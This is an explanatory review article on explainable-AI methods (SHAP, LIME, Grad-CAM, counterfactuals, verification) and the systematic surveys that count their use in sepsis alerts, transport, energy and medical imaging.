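# Explainable AI in safety-critical decisions in medicine, transport and infrastructure: what the surveys have found

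## Explanation methods and the decisions they are used for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model learns its rule from past cases, and the rule may consist of millions of numbers that nobody could follow. An explanation method is a technique for making part of that rule understandable. Researchers have applied such methods to medical diagnosis, driving, air traffic control, power grids and the upkeep of railways and bridges, all fields where a wrong output can injure or kill people.

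A sepsis warning on a hospital ward is a typical case. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which was used at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. TREWS turns a patient's history and current measurements into a risk score. After an alert, the doctor opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information comes in. To help the doctor decide, the page lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important. The developers chose which to star by replacing each measurement with the population average and ranking the measurements by how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians at five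 hospitals confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Clinicians want more from a sepsis alert than the reasons for it. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, doctors and other hospital staff, who asked for the risk as a number, trends in vital signs and laboratory results, the variables behind the prediction and a clear next step. According to the 2026 review *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, safe use also depends on knowing how many false alarms to expect and whether the risk figures are calibrated, meaning that about 60 in every 100 patients with a score of 60% develop sepsis. Explanation methods address only the request for variables. The 20 doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed did not think that following the model's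 logic in an individual case would change their decisions. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had built and validated the model on. The study covered one hospital and one well-liked system, but it is a reason not to assume that a missing explanation is what keeps people from using a model.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

A safety-critical decision system makes or advises on decisions where an error can cause death, injury or the loss of an essential service. Examples include TREWS and the software that steers a car or balances a power grid. Surveys do not all use the same definition. *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2024) also includes systems that can unsettle financial markets or limit a person's opportunities for a good life, which would cover an algorithm that assigns children to schools.

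The more important division for explanation is between systems that advise a person and systems that act alone. A doctor who reads a TREWS alert can overrule it, and a good explanation might lead the doctor to do so. When a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an explanation may help an engineer repair the software or an investigator assign blame, but it comes too late to change the car's decision.

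Some systems automate one decision but leave the next to people. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital alert that called the rapid response team automatically. Inpatient mortality was lower with the alert, and the team was called out more often. Because the call is automatic, an explanation cannot change it, but one could reach the team in time for them to use it when deciding what to do for the patient.

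### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

The surest way to know why a model gave an output is to use an interpretable model, one whose reasoning people can read directly in its structure. Examples are a short decision tree and a formula with a few terms. The sepsis alert that TREWS replaced was interpretable in this sense. It fired when a patient met at least two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response and one for organ dysfunction, so a nurse could check it by hand. But clinicians disliked it because it kept alerting them to patients whose diagnosis was already clear. Experts wrote that rule, however, so we can learn little from its failings about interpretable models that a computer fits to data.

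When people cannot read a model directly, a separate procedure can compute a post-hoc explanation after training. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known criticism of this practice. It argues, in part, that black boxes are often unnecessary, because simple models tend to predict about as well as complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Rudin worked on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models to find and correct errors in the data improved performance much more.

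The rest of Rudin's argument is about faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. It can also reproduce the model's outputs through a different computation. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that predicts from race could match many of its outputs, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first model used race.

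Many researchers reject the first part of this. Wiggerthale and Reich repeat the common view that more explainable models usually predict less accurately. Rudin accepts that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) has brought major gains on images, where it is also harder to define a readable model. The argument about faithfulness is strongest against methods that build a stand-in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as how much the output changes when one reading changes, can be true without being complete. Whether a readable model does as well as the black box has to be tested for each task by building both.

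### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

The most common post-hoc explanations in the surveys are feature attributions, which give each input a score for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced one such method, SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who jointly produced it. In SHAP, the contributors are the model's inputs, and the total is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

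The computation starts with no information about the patient and adds the readings one at a time, recording how much the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which readings came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the values of the inputs in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

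A hypothetical sepsis model with two inputs, blood pressure and lactate (an acid that builds up in the blood of very ill patients), can show the arithmetic. The model gives a risk of 10% when both readings are ordinary, 30% when only lactate is high, 20% when only blood pressure is low, and 60% when lactate is high and blood pressure is low. For simplicity, this example treats an unknown reading as an ordinary one.

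| Order of adding the readings | Points from lactate | Points from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Blood pressure first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Lactate gets 30 points and blood pressure 20, which add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Much of SHAP's appeal comes from their proof that only one set of scores has this property along with two others: an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

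The Shapley scores still need careful interpretation. On their own, the abnormal lactate and blood pressure readings add 20 and 10 points to the risk. Another 20 points appear only when both are abnormal, and the Shapley rule splits those evenly. The method behind the TREWS stars would give different numbers. Swapping the lactate for an ordinary value lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, a drop of 40 points, and swapping the blood pressure lowers it to 30%, a drop of 30. Those scores add up to 70, more than the 50-point rise they are meant to explain. Both methods rank lactate first here and describe the same model correctly, but the Shapley rule divides the total rise between the readings, while the TREWS method measures how far the risk falls when one reading is replaced.

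Neither set of numbers shows that treating the lactate or the blood pressure would lower the patient's risk. The 30 points describe the model's output. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood but left the infection alone would lower the score and might do nothing for the patient. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. Hospital data also reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test, and doctors mostly order a lactate test when they are already worried. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a study of an emergency-department alert, found that fewer than 5% of the patients without sepsis had a lactate result within the first hour. Some of the risk a model attributes to lactate may therefore reflect a doctor's suspicion, which treating the lactate would not change.

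The formula also takes a lot of computation because it needs a value for every possible group of inputs, which means four values for two inputs and about a trillion for forty. In practice, software samples the groups or exploits the structure of particular kinds of model. Many versions also treat the inputs as independent, so they average over combinations of readings that rarely occur in real patients.

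### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, such as why this patient set off the alert, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all cases. SHAP and LIME are both local methods. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values for a particular prediction, and *midr* (2025), a paper on another explanation method, describes both SHAP and LIME as breaking down the prediction for an individual observation. The 30 points for lactate therefore apply to one patient, and the values are recalculated for the next. Surveys often misclassify SHAP as global. Wiggerthale and Reich, for example, name LIME as a local method and SHAP as one that explains overall model behaviour.

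SHAP becomes a global account only when someone aggregates the values. The usual way is to average their absolute size over $n$ patients:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(p)}\bigr|$$

*Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* aggregates its analysis in this way. It ranks MR-proADM, a blood marker, and SOFA, an organ failure score, as the strongest predictors of death in hospital. Such rankings are useful for checking a model against medical knowledge, but the averages don't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk. They also give low ranks to inputs that are decisive for only a few patients. An input that adds 40 points for one patient in a hundred and nothing for the others scores 0.4, and ranks below an input that shifts every patient by one point. A survey that classifies every SHAP study as "global" will overstate how many researchers examined whole models.

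### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME is the older of the two methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that even a very complicated model may behave simply near a single case. LIME fits a small, readable model to the complicated model's predictions near that case and presents the small model's coefficients as the explanation. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

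The procedure first describes the case in terms that a person can follow, such as the presence or absence of each symptom, word or patch of an image. It then makes several thousand altered copies of the case with some of those components switched off, and runs the original model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight according to its closeness to the real case. Finally LIME picks a limited number of components and fits a linear model to the weighted results. In symbols, the explanation is

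$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, and $z'$ the on-off description of the altered copy $z$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, in which $D$ measures distance from the real case and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

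In the sepsis example, the choice of $\sigma$ changes the scores even though the patient and the model stay the same. There are only four versions of the patient, with risks of 10, 20, 30 and 60%. With a very wide neighbourhood, the four count equally, and the best-fitting line gives lactate 30 points and blood pressure 20. These are also the Shapley values, but the line predicts a risk of 55% for the real patient, while the model's output was 60%. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the version with both readings switched off hardly counts, and the scores move to 40 and 30. Lundberg and Lee showed that one weighting always makes this regression return the Shapley values, and they criticised LIME for setting its weights by rule of thumb.

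LIME's explanations also vary because the method relies on random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) documents uncertainty in LIME's output that users should not overlook. Some model behaviour also cannot be described in terms of which image patches are present or absent. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can convey that, because the colour covers the whole image.

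### Grad-CAM: a heatmap for images

When a neural network classifies an image, such as a chest X-ray that a doctor ordered to find the source of an infection, the usual explanation is a heatmap. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) marks the regions that most raised the network's score for a class, such as pneumonia. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image the network detected a particular pattern.

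Grad-CAM first measures how much the score $y^c$ for class $c$ would rise if the value in each cell of feature map $A^k$ rose slightly. Averaging that sensitivity over the map's $Z$ cells gives one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero, which is the job of the function called ReLU:

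$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to hazy patches and another to the edges of ribs. If more haze raises the pneumonia score, the first feature map gets a positive weight and the heatmap highlights the hazy areas. If rib edges lower the score, the heatmap leaves them out. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the heatmaps locate objects less well without this step. Discarding them also means that a region that lowers the pneumonia score looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

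The result is also blurry. In the networks they used, the grid had 14 cells by 14, which software stretches to cover the whole image, so a small nodule can disappear inside one cell. Rudin makes a more fundamental criticism, that a heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. Rudin's example is a photograph of a dog for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" heatmaps look nearly identical. Grad-CAM does better than many heatmaps on that test because its weights are specific to the class, and in a picture of a cat and a dog it highlights a different animal for each label. Rudin's criticism still applies to the X-ray, because a bright patch over the left lung could mean that the network detected fluid, a scar or the edge of a pacemaker.

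### Counterfactuals, concepts and written reasoning

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If $t$ is the risk at which the alert fires, the method searches for the closest case $x'$ to the real case $x$ that falls below it:

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<t$$

Suppose the alert in the sepsis example fires at a predicted risk of 50%. The predicted risk would have been 20% with an ordinary lactate, or 30% with an ordinary blood pressure, so either change would have prevented the alert. Both counterfactuals are correct, and the designer's choice of distance measure $d$ determines which one the doctor sees. An unrestricted search may also return impossible changes, such as making the patient younger. Like a SHAP value, a counterfactual describes the model and does not show what effect a treatment would have.

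Concept-based explanations use ideas that experts already work with. A radiologist might be told that there is fluid around the lung, rather than shown a highlighted patch on an X-ray. Some networks are built to predict a list of named signs first and compute the diagnosis only from that list, so a doctor can correct a sign and see how the diagnosis changes. Other methods identify activity in an already trained network that corresponds to a concept, then measure how strongly that activity affects the output. In both cases, someone has to choose the concepts and usually label many examples of each. A model may also rely on patterns that medicine has no name for.

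Language models can write out their reasoning in sentences, before or after giving an answer. These explanations are easier to read than any other kind, but they are also outputs of the model, and even fluent reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer. Their faithfulness needs to be tested, as it does for every post-hoc method.

### Who uses explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues observed that whether an explanation is understandable depends on its audience. Developers use explanations to find faults, and they have the time and training to read dense ones. In one example Ribeiro and colleagues cite, the patient's ID number in a medical dataset correlated heavily with the outcome. A model trained on that dataset would look accurate in testing but fail with new patients. A feature attribution would reveal the problem by listing the ID number near the top.

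Operators work with a system's output as it arrives. They include ward doctors, drivers, air traffic controllers and engineers in grid control rooms, and their time is limited. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians using TREWS had little chance to explore the feature importance measures because too much else needed their attention.

Regulators have to judge a system over all the cases it will meet. Explanations of single cases give them only anecdotes unless someone selects the cases carefully or aggregates the results. Affected people, such as patients and passengers, seldom see the screen. They may want to know whether the system had the right facts about them. Rudin gives the example of a risk score widely used in American courts, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error, and the person described is well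 placed to spot it.

### Three stages of maturity

A system is a prototype while its developers have tested it only on stored data. It is in prospective study when they test it live on new cases, and in routine use when it is part of ordinary operation. Research on sepsis prediction is still mostly at the prototype stage. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found eight eligible studies of models that update as new data arrive, and the evidence was mostly retrospective. By their classification, three of the eight models explained their predictions, two did so in part, and for the other three explanation was absent or secondary.

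A system can also be in routine use without a regulator's approval. TREWS was running in an emergency department in November 2017. Its commercial successor, from Bayesian Health, received clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration in May 2026, according to the company's announcement in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

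A single system can pass through all three stages, as COMPOSER did at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model separated patients with and without sepsis very well on earlier emergency-department data, scoring about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with the threshold set to catch 80% of cases, only about one alert in five was correct. Physicians then reviewed the model's outputs in real time during a silent trial, and the developers adjusted it. In December 2022 the alert went live in two emergency departments, where nurses saw the warning together with the model's top reasons. Over the following five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model projected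 without the alert.

The study compared periods before and after the launch, without randomisation, and the benefit appeared at only one of the two sites. The warning, the reasons and the staff training were introduced together. The evidence from live use is therefore for COMPOSER as a whole, and nobody has measured what its explanations contributed.

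## What surveys across sectors have counted

The COMPOSER study covers one system at one university hospital. Systematic reviews can show how widely researchers use explanation methods, and for which decisions, by searching the literature under stated rules and counting the papers that meet them. The one closest to this subject is by Wiggerthale and Reich. On 10 July 2024 they searched the digital libraries of IEEE and ACM, the professional bodies for electrical engineers and computer scientists, for papers published since 2020. Each title had to contain a word for explanation, a word for machine learning and a word for a critical field, such as "hospital", "power" or "autonomous driving". They found 508 records and kept 84 papers after removing duplicates and earlier reviews and reading the abstracts.

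Health accounts for 38 of the 84 papers, digital infrastructure (mostly communication networks and their defence against attack) for 20, transport for 14 and energy for 9. Drinking water and financial markets have one each. SHAP appears in 32 papers, LIME in 18 and class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM, in 8. Some papers use several methods, and a few discuss explanation without using any. The low count for class activation maps is a little surprising, because images were the most common input in the health papers. It is perhaps partly because some groups used LIME on images instead, for example to mark the regions of a brain scan that influenced a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

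SHAP leads the counts, but it did not always perform best when methods were compared. Two of the health papers compared methods; one found SHAP more stable than LIME, and the other found LIME and Grad-CAM more reliable. In a study of botnet detection, DeepLIFT, a less common method, gave more faithful and consistent explanations than SHAP or LIME.

Wiggerthale and Reich also sorted the papers by type. They counted 31 frameworks, 28 new methods, 15 empirical studies, 8 use cases and 2 purely conceptual works, and concluded that researchers in this area are practice-oriented. The counts could equally support the opposite conclusion, since frameworks and new methods together outnumber empirical studies by almost four to one.

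### Trust comes before safety

In every sector, most authors wanted explanations at least partly to make users trust the model. Others wanted to improve a model, for instance by finding bias in it, or to learn something from it, such as a sign of disease that doctors do not yet know. Wiggerthale and Reich give no counts for these purposes, so "most" is their judgement from reading the papers.

When screening abstracts, they tried to exclude papers that were about trust and contained little about safety. Trust was still the leading purpose among the remaining papers, so its share of the whole literature is probably larger. The exclusion rule also makes the sector counts harder to interpret, because a field whose researchers often mention trust in their abstracts will have lost more papers than one whose researchers write about faults.

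Trust in a model is only loosely related to safety, because more trust helps only if users trust the right outputs. Wiggerthale and Reich think trust matters mainly where hesitation is dangerous, as when a remote pilot has seconds to react to a warning. But a user who trusts the model more will also accept more of its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias.

The review identifies three ways in which explanations could contribute directly to safety. The first is reliability, which means using explanations during development to remove bias, raise accuracy or make a model more robust. For example, developers might retrain a model without the patient ID numbers it had relied on. Reliability is the easiest of the three to test, because developers can check whether the retrained model makes fewer errors on new cases.

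Validation goes further and tests whether a model works properly, and for good reasons, under realistic conditions. Wiggerthale and Reich take their example from Liu and Müller, who studied a neural network that keeps a car in its lane. Liu and Müller computed a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the network, then altered pixels to test whether the network depended on the highlighted features. Finally, they used a physical model of the car to calculate where the steering decision would take it, so that a person could judge the path. This last step can catch a bad decision even if the heatmap is wrong, but only in the scenes that somebody looks at.

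Verification means showing that a model behaves correctly for every input within stated limits. Wiggerthale and Reich accept that nobody can verify a model for all possible inputs, and they look for methods that can verify it for some.

### A proof about a stand-in

Their main example of verification is *Guaranteeing Correctness in Black-Box Machine Learning* (Khan, Nauman and colleagues, 2024), which used four medical datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on thyroid cancer. Khan and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP rely on heuristics and cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct. They instead use a neural network to generate synthetic data and fit a decision tree to those data. They then convert the tree into a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states under fixed rules. Software can then examine every state the tokens can reach. They present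 the result as a guarantee for the original black box.

That claim is too strong. In Wiggerthale and Reich's account of the method, a decision passes the check if the token ends in the place that matches the patient's actual diagnosis. For patients in a dataset, the diagnosis is already known, and the procedure amounts to an elaborate test of accuracy. A doctor who consults the model about a new patient doesn't have the diagnosis yet, so can't run the check.

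A proof that covered new patients would need a general requirement, for example that every tumour with certain measurements must be classified as malignant. Such requirements are hard to write. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that established safety methods fit machine learning badly, partly because it has no clear, pre-defined specification to assess a system against.

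Suppose, though, that doctors do agree on a requirement. Let $R$ be the set of patients it applies to and $c$ the answer it demands, and suppose that software proves that the tree $g$ gives the answer $c$ for everyone in $R$. For the neural network $f$, it follows only that

$$f(x)=c \iff f(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{for every } x\in R.$$

The network meets the requirement for exactly the patients on whom it agrees with the tree. Wherever the two disagree within $R$, the network is wrong by the doctors' own standard, and the proof does not rule this out.

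Everything now depends on how often the tree and the network agree, and developers can usually only estimate that from a sample. Say they compare the two on 1,000 randomly chosen patients from $R$ and find no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were $\varepsilon$, the chance of this result would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$, which stays above 5% until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.3%. The network could still break the requirement for about three patients in every thousand. The developers would have learned just as much by testing the network directly against the requirement on the same 1,000 patients, without building a tree. The estimate also assumes that the sample resembles the patients the system will be used on, which is doubtful if the data are synthetic.

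The tree may still help developers see where to look for faults. If it predicts well enough, the hospital could use it instead of the network. The proof would then cover the system that makes the decision, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

Other researchers apply formal methods to the neural network itself and accept a narrower result. In work described by the University of York, software groups inputs that share a label into clusters and finds a radius around each cluster's centre within which the network provably never changes its answer. The guarantee covers only these "safe regions", and an answer can be constant and wrong. Verifying an entire network often takes too much computation, so Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, train the network so that its decision boundary breaks into smaller submodels that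 software can check. This covers the majority of decisions. The unverified ones matter a great deal in a safety-critical system, since unusual cases may well be among them.

### The R4VR framework and its first trial

Wiggerthale and Reich combine reliability, validation and verification in the R4VR framework. The developer first uses explanations to improve the model, then tries it in realistic conditions with a human expert who can correct it, and finally defines the range of cases in which people may use it. The user works through the same stages in reverse. A doctor would check that the patient falls within the approved range, judge the prediction by its explanation and then compare it with experience. The second step is demanding because it depends on the doctor being able to recognise a wrong prediction from its explanation.

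In 2024 nobody had tried the framework on a real task. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) reported a first trial, using a public collection of photographs of steel surfaces, some with defects such as scratches. The developers trained two neural networks and had the system issue a warning when the networks disagreed or when either was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and looked at how much its answers varied. After they retrained the system and added brightness limits, it classified about 96% of the test images correctly. It misclassified six images, less than 0.1%, without issuing a warning, and two of these showed defective parts that would have passed inspection.

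This is a good result for steel inspection, but it is weak evidence that explanations help. The automatic warnings came from disagreement, uncertainty and brightness, and they flagged 1,665 images. The developers then used Grad-CAM to check the images that had triggered no warning, and found 67 where the heatmap missed the defect. The trial did not compare the system with and without heatmaps.

The error rate is probably too low as well, because the developers had studied the test images to find the networks' weaknesses before using the same images for the final test. They had no production line on which to try the system, so no inspector has used it at work. They also judged the risks of steel inspection too low to justify involving an expert. In this trial, they used "verification" to mean setting limits and testing within them, without formal proof.

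### Where other reviews agree

Earlier and later reviews found health among the most common sectors and SHAP among the most common methods, though their counts differ greatly. *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Islam and colleagues, 2022) covered 137 articles, 65 of which belonged to no particular sector. Health was the most common sector among the other 72. The most common methods, SHAP and Grad-CAM, appeared in only seven articles each, and dozens of others appeared once.

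The largest of these reviews, *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024), covered 512 journal articles from Web of Science published between January 2021 and February 2024. Health was again the most common field, and SHAP was more common than LIME. Explanations were post-hoc in 79% of the articles, while 12% used interpretable models and the rest combined the two. More than 58% of the articles did not evaluate their explanations at all.

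Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found a different order of sectors, with civil engineering (10 of their 44 articles) ahead of health (8). They wanted studies that make predictions from numbers, so they excluded work on raw images whose only explanation was a heatmap, which removes much of medical imaging. However, the search string printed in their review includes biomedical, imaging or sensing terms, which should have favoured medicine.

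| Review | Papers | Leading sectors | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 137 | Health 30, industry 10, transport 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Wiggerthale and Reich | 84 | Health 38, digital infrastructure 20, transport 14 | 32 | 18 |
| Saarela and Podgorelec | 512 | Health | Most common | Second |
| Hettikankanamage and colleagues | 44 | Civil engineering 10, health 8, energy 6 | 35 | 10 |

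SHAP's share is 5% of the papers in the first review, 38% in the second and 80% in the last. Some of this increase may reflect a rapid rise in popularity, but the reviews also differ in the papers they include. The last review covers 2017 to 2023, so its papers are no newer than those in the second. It is also restricted to numerical data, which favours SHAP, whereas the first review includes many papers written to introduce their own methods.

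The reviews' agreement on SHAP is also less independent than it looks, because they draw on overlapping literature. More of the articles in Saarela and Podgorelec's review came from *IEEE Access* than from any other journal. Wiggerthale and Reich searched the IEEE library, which includes that journal, and so did Hettikankanamage and colleagues. Still, SHAP ranks first or ties for first under four quite different sets of rules, so its lead probably reflects the research literature itself.

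### What a count of papers can show

All these figures count publications, which are a poor guide to adoption. A sepsis alert used in several hospitals may produce one paper, and so may a classifier that a student trains on a downloaded dataset. A company that builds explanations into a control-room product may publish nothing. Medicine also has well-known public datasets, such as the breast cancer data that Khan and colleagues used, which alone could explain part of its lead.

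Small changes to the selection rules can also greatly change a count. Hettikankanamage and colleagues removed 108 of their 152 eligible articles because they had not appeared in top-quartile journals. Kabir, Hossain and Andersson (2025), in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, began with 3,173 records and ended with 101. Their selection contains 41 papers from 2022 and only 9 from 2025, a drop they attribute to slow indexing and an incomplete final year.

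Saarela and Podgorelec searched for "XAI" and "explainable artificial intelligence", but they note that many papers use decision trees or logistic regression without calling them explanation methods. The ratio of 79% to 12% therefore partly reflects what researchers call their work and probably understates the use of interpretable models. Some models may also have been wrongly labelled as interpretable, since 19% of the articles that reported an interpretable model had used a deep neural network.

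Wiggerthale and Reich included "5G", "6G" and "Internet of Things" among their title words, which helps to explain why digital infrastructure came second. Their list has no word for railways, bridges or ships, so the search would have missed a paper called "Explainable deep learning for bridge inspection". They acknowledge that searching two computing libraries will miss relevant work published elsewhere. It missed the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, which followed the systems in routine use, because they appeared in a medical journal. Their titles would also have excluded them, since neither contains a word for explanation.

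## What surveys of medicine have found

Most reviews limited to medicine search medical databases such as PubMed as well as computing libraries, so they find work that Wiggerthale and Reich missed. They also show that researchers choose an explanation method mainly according to the type of data. Researchers tend to use SHAP and LIME for health records and laboratory values, Grad-CAM for scans and photographs, and attention weights for text and for signals such as heart traces.

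### Why the method follows the data

The pattern is clearest in reviews that cover only one kind of data. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies with an explanation method; 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. In two reviews of images, Grad-CAM was the most common method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs of the mouth, found 47 studies that used explanation methods, including 31 that used Grad-CAM, three SHAP and one LIME. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, list 61 studies, of which 36 used Grad-CAM, six SHAP and two LIME.

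The reasons are largely practical. SHAP and LIME give each input a score, which is useful when the input has a name, such as age or lactate, but a score for a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of a convolutional network, which the tree-based models that researchers often fit to tables don't have. The match between method and data therefore shows which software works with which model, and is not evidence that the explanations are good.

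Researchers also choose explanation methods partly out of habit. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) found that they sometimes applied SHAP to models people could already understand. One prostate cancer study used logistic regression, a formula that gives each marker a fixed weight, and then computed SHAP values to show how much each marker mattered.

Signals and text are sequences, and many of the networks that process them use a mechanism called attention. The network gives each segment of the sequence a weight and passes on the weighted sum:

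$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's internal description of segment $i$, $s_i$ is the relevance score the network computes for it, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Because the network already computes the weights, researchers can colour a heart trace by them with almost no extra work and present the result as an explanation.

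The colours can mislead, because a segment's contribution depends on its description as well as its weight. Suppose each description is a single number that raises the predicted risk. One heartbeat has a weight of 0.8 and a description of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a description of 2. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.4. The display would highlight the first heartbeat, although the second contributes five times as much.

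### Counts for medicine as a whole

Three recent reviews cover medicine more broadly. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) reviewed 62 studies published from 2018 to 2025 in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Shiddik (2026) reviewed 70 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, and Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed 36. Many of the studies used more than one method.

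| Review | Studies | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | 62 | 22 (35%) | 18 (29%) | 15 (24%) | 9 (15%) |
| Shiddik | 70 | 38 (54%) | 21 (30%) | 16 (23%) | 14 (20%) |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | 21 (58%) | about 11 (31%) | about 12 (33%) | Not given |

SHAP ranks first in all three, but the exact figures are not very reliable. Abbas and colleagues broke down their counts by type of data, and the breakdown conflicts with their totals. They report 15 studies in total that used Grad-CAM but 22 that used it on images, and nine in total that used attention but 14 that used it on text or genetic data. A study with several kinds of data could be counted in more than one category, but no single category should exceed the total.

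The survey's ranking of medical fields has a similar problem. It puts radiology first with 14 studies, followed by oncology with 13, neurology with nine, cardiology with eight and intensive care with six. But in the survey's list of the 62 studies, only five are labelled "radiology" and ten "oncology". Some of the cancer studies used scans, so the difference may come from counting them under both fields.

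In Shiddik's review, oncology accounts for 40% of studies, followed by cardiology (21%), infectious diseases (14%), clinical decision support (13%) and neurology (11%). Radiology is not a separate category, so a study of tumours on scans would presumably count as oncology. A larger problem is that the review's table of 12 representative studies includes five that it describes as reviews or surveys. A survey can discuss SHAP without applying it, so the 54% is better read as the share of papers that feature SHAP than as the share that used it. The search figures are also inconsistent, since Shiddik reports 1,200 initial records but the results listed for the six databases total 6,750.

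### From a scan to a heatmap

Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a lung cancer system by Haque and colleagues that uses these methods. The clinician uploads an image to a web page, and a convolutional network classifies it. Grad-CAM then produces a heatmap for the predicted class, and SHAP separately scores the features or pixels. The clinician sees the predicted class with both explanations and can compare the bright regions with what a radiologist would examine.

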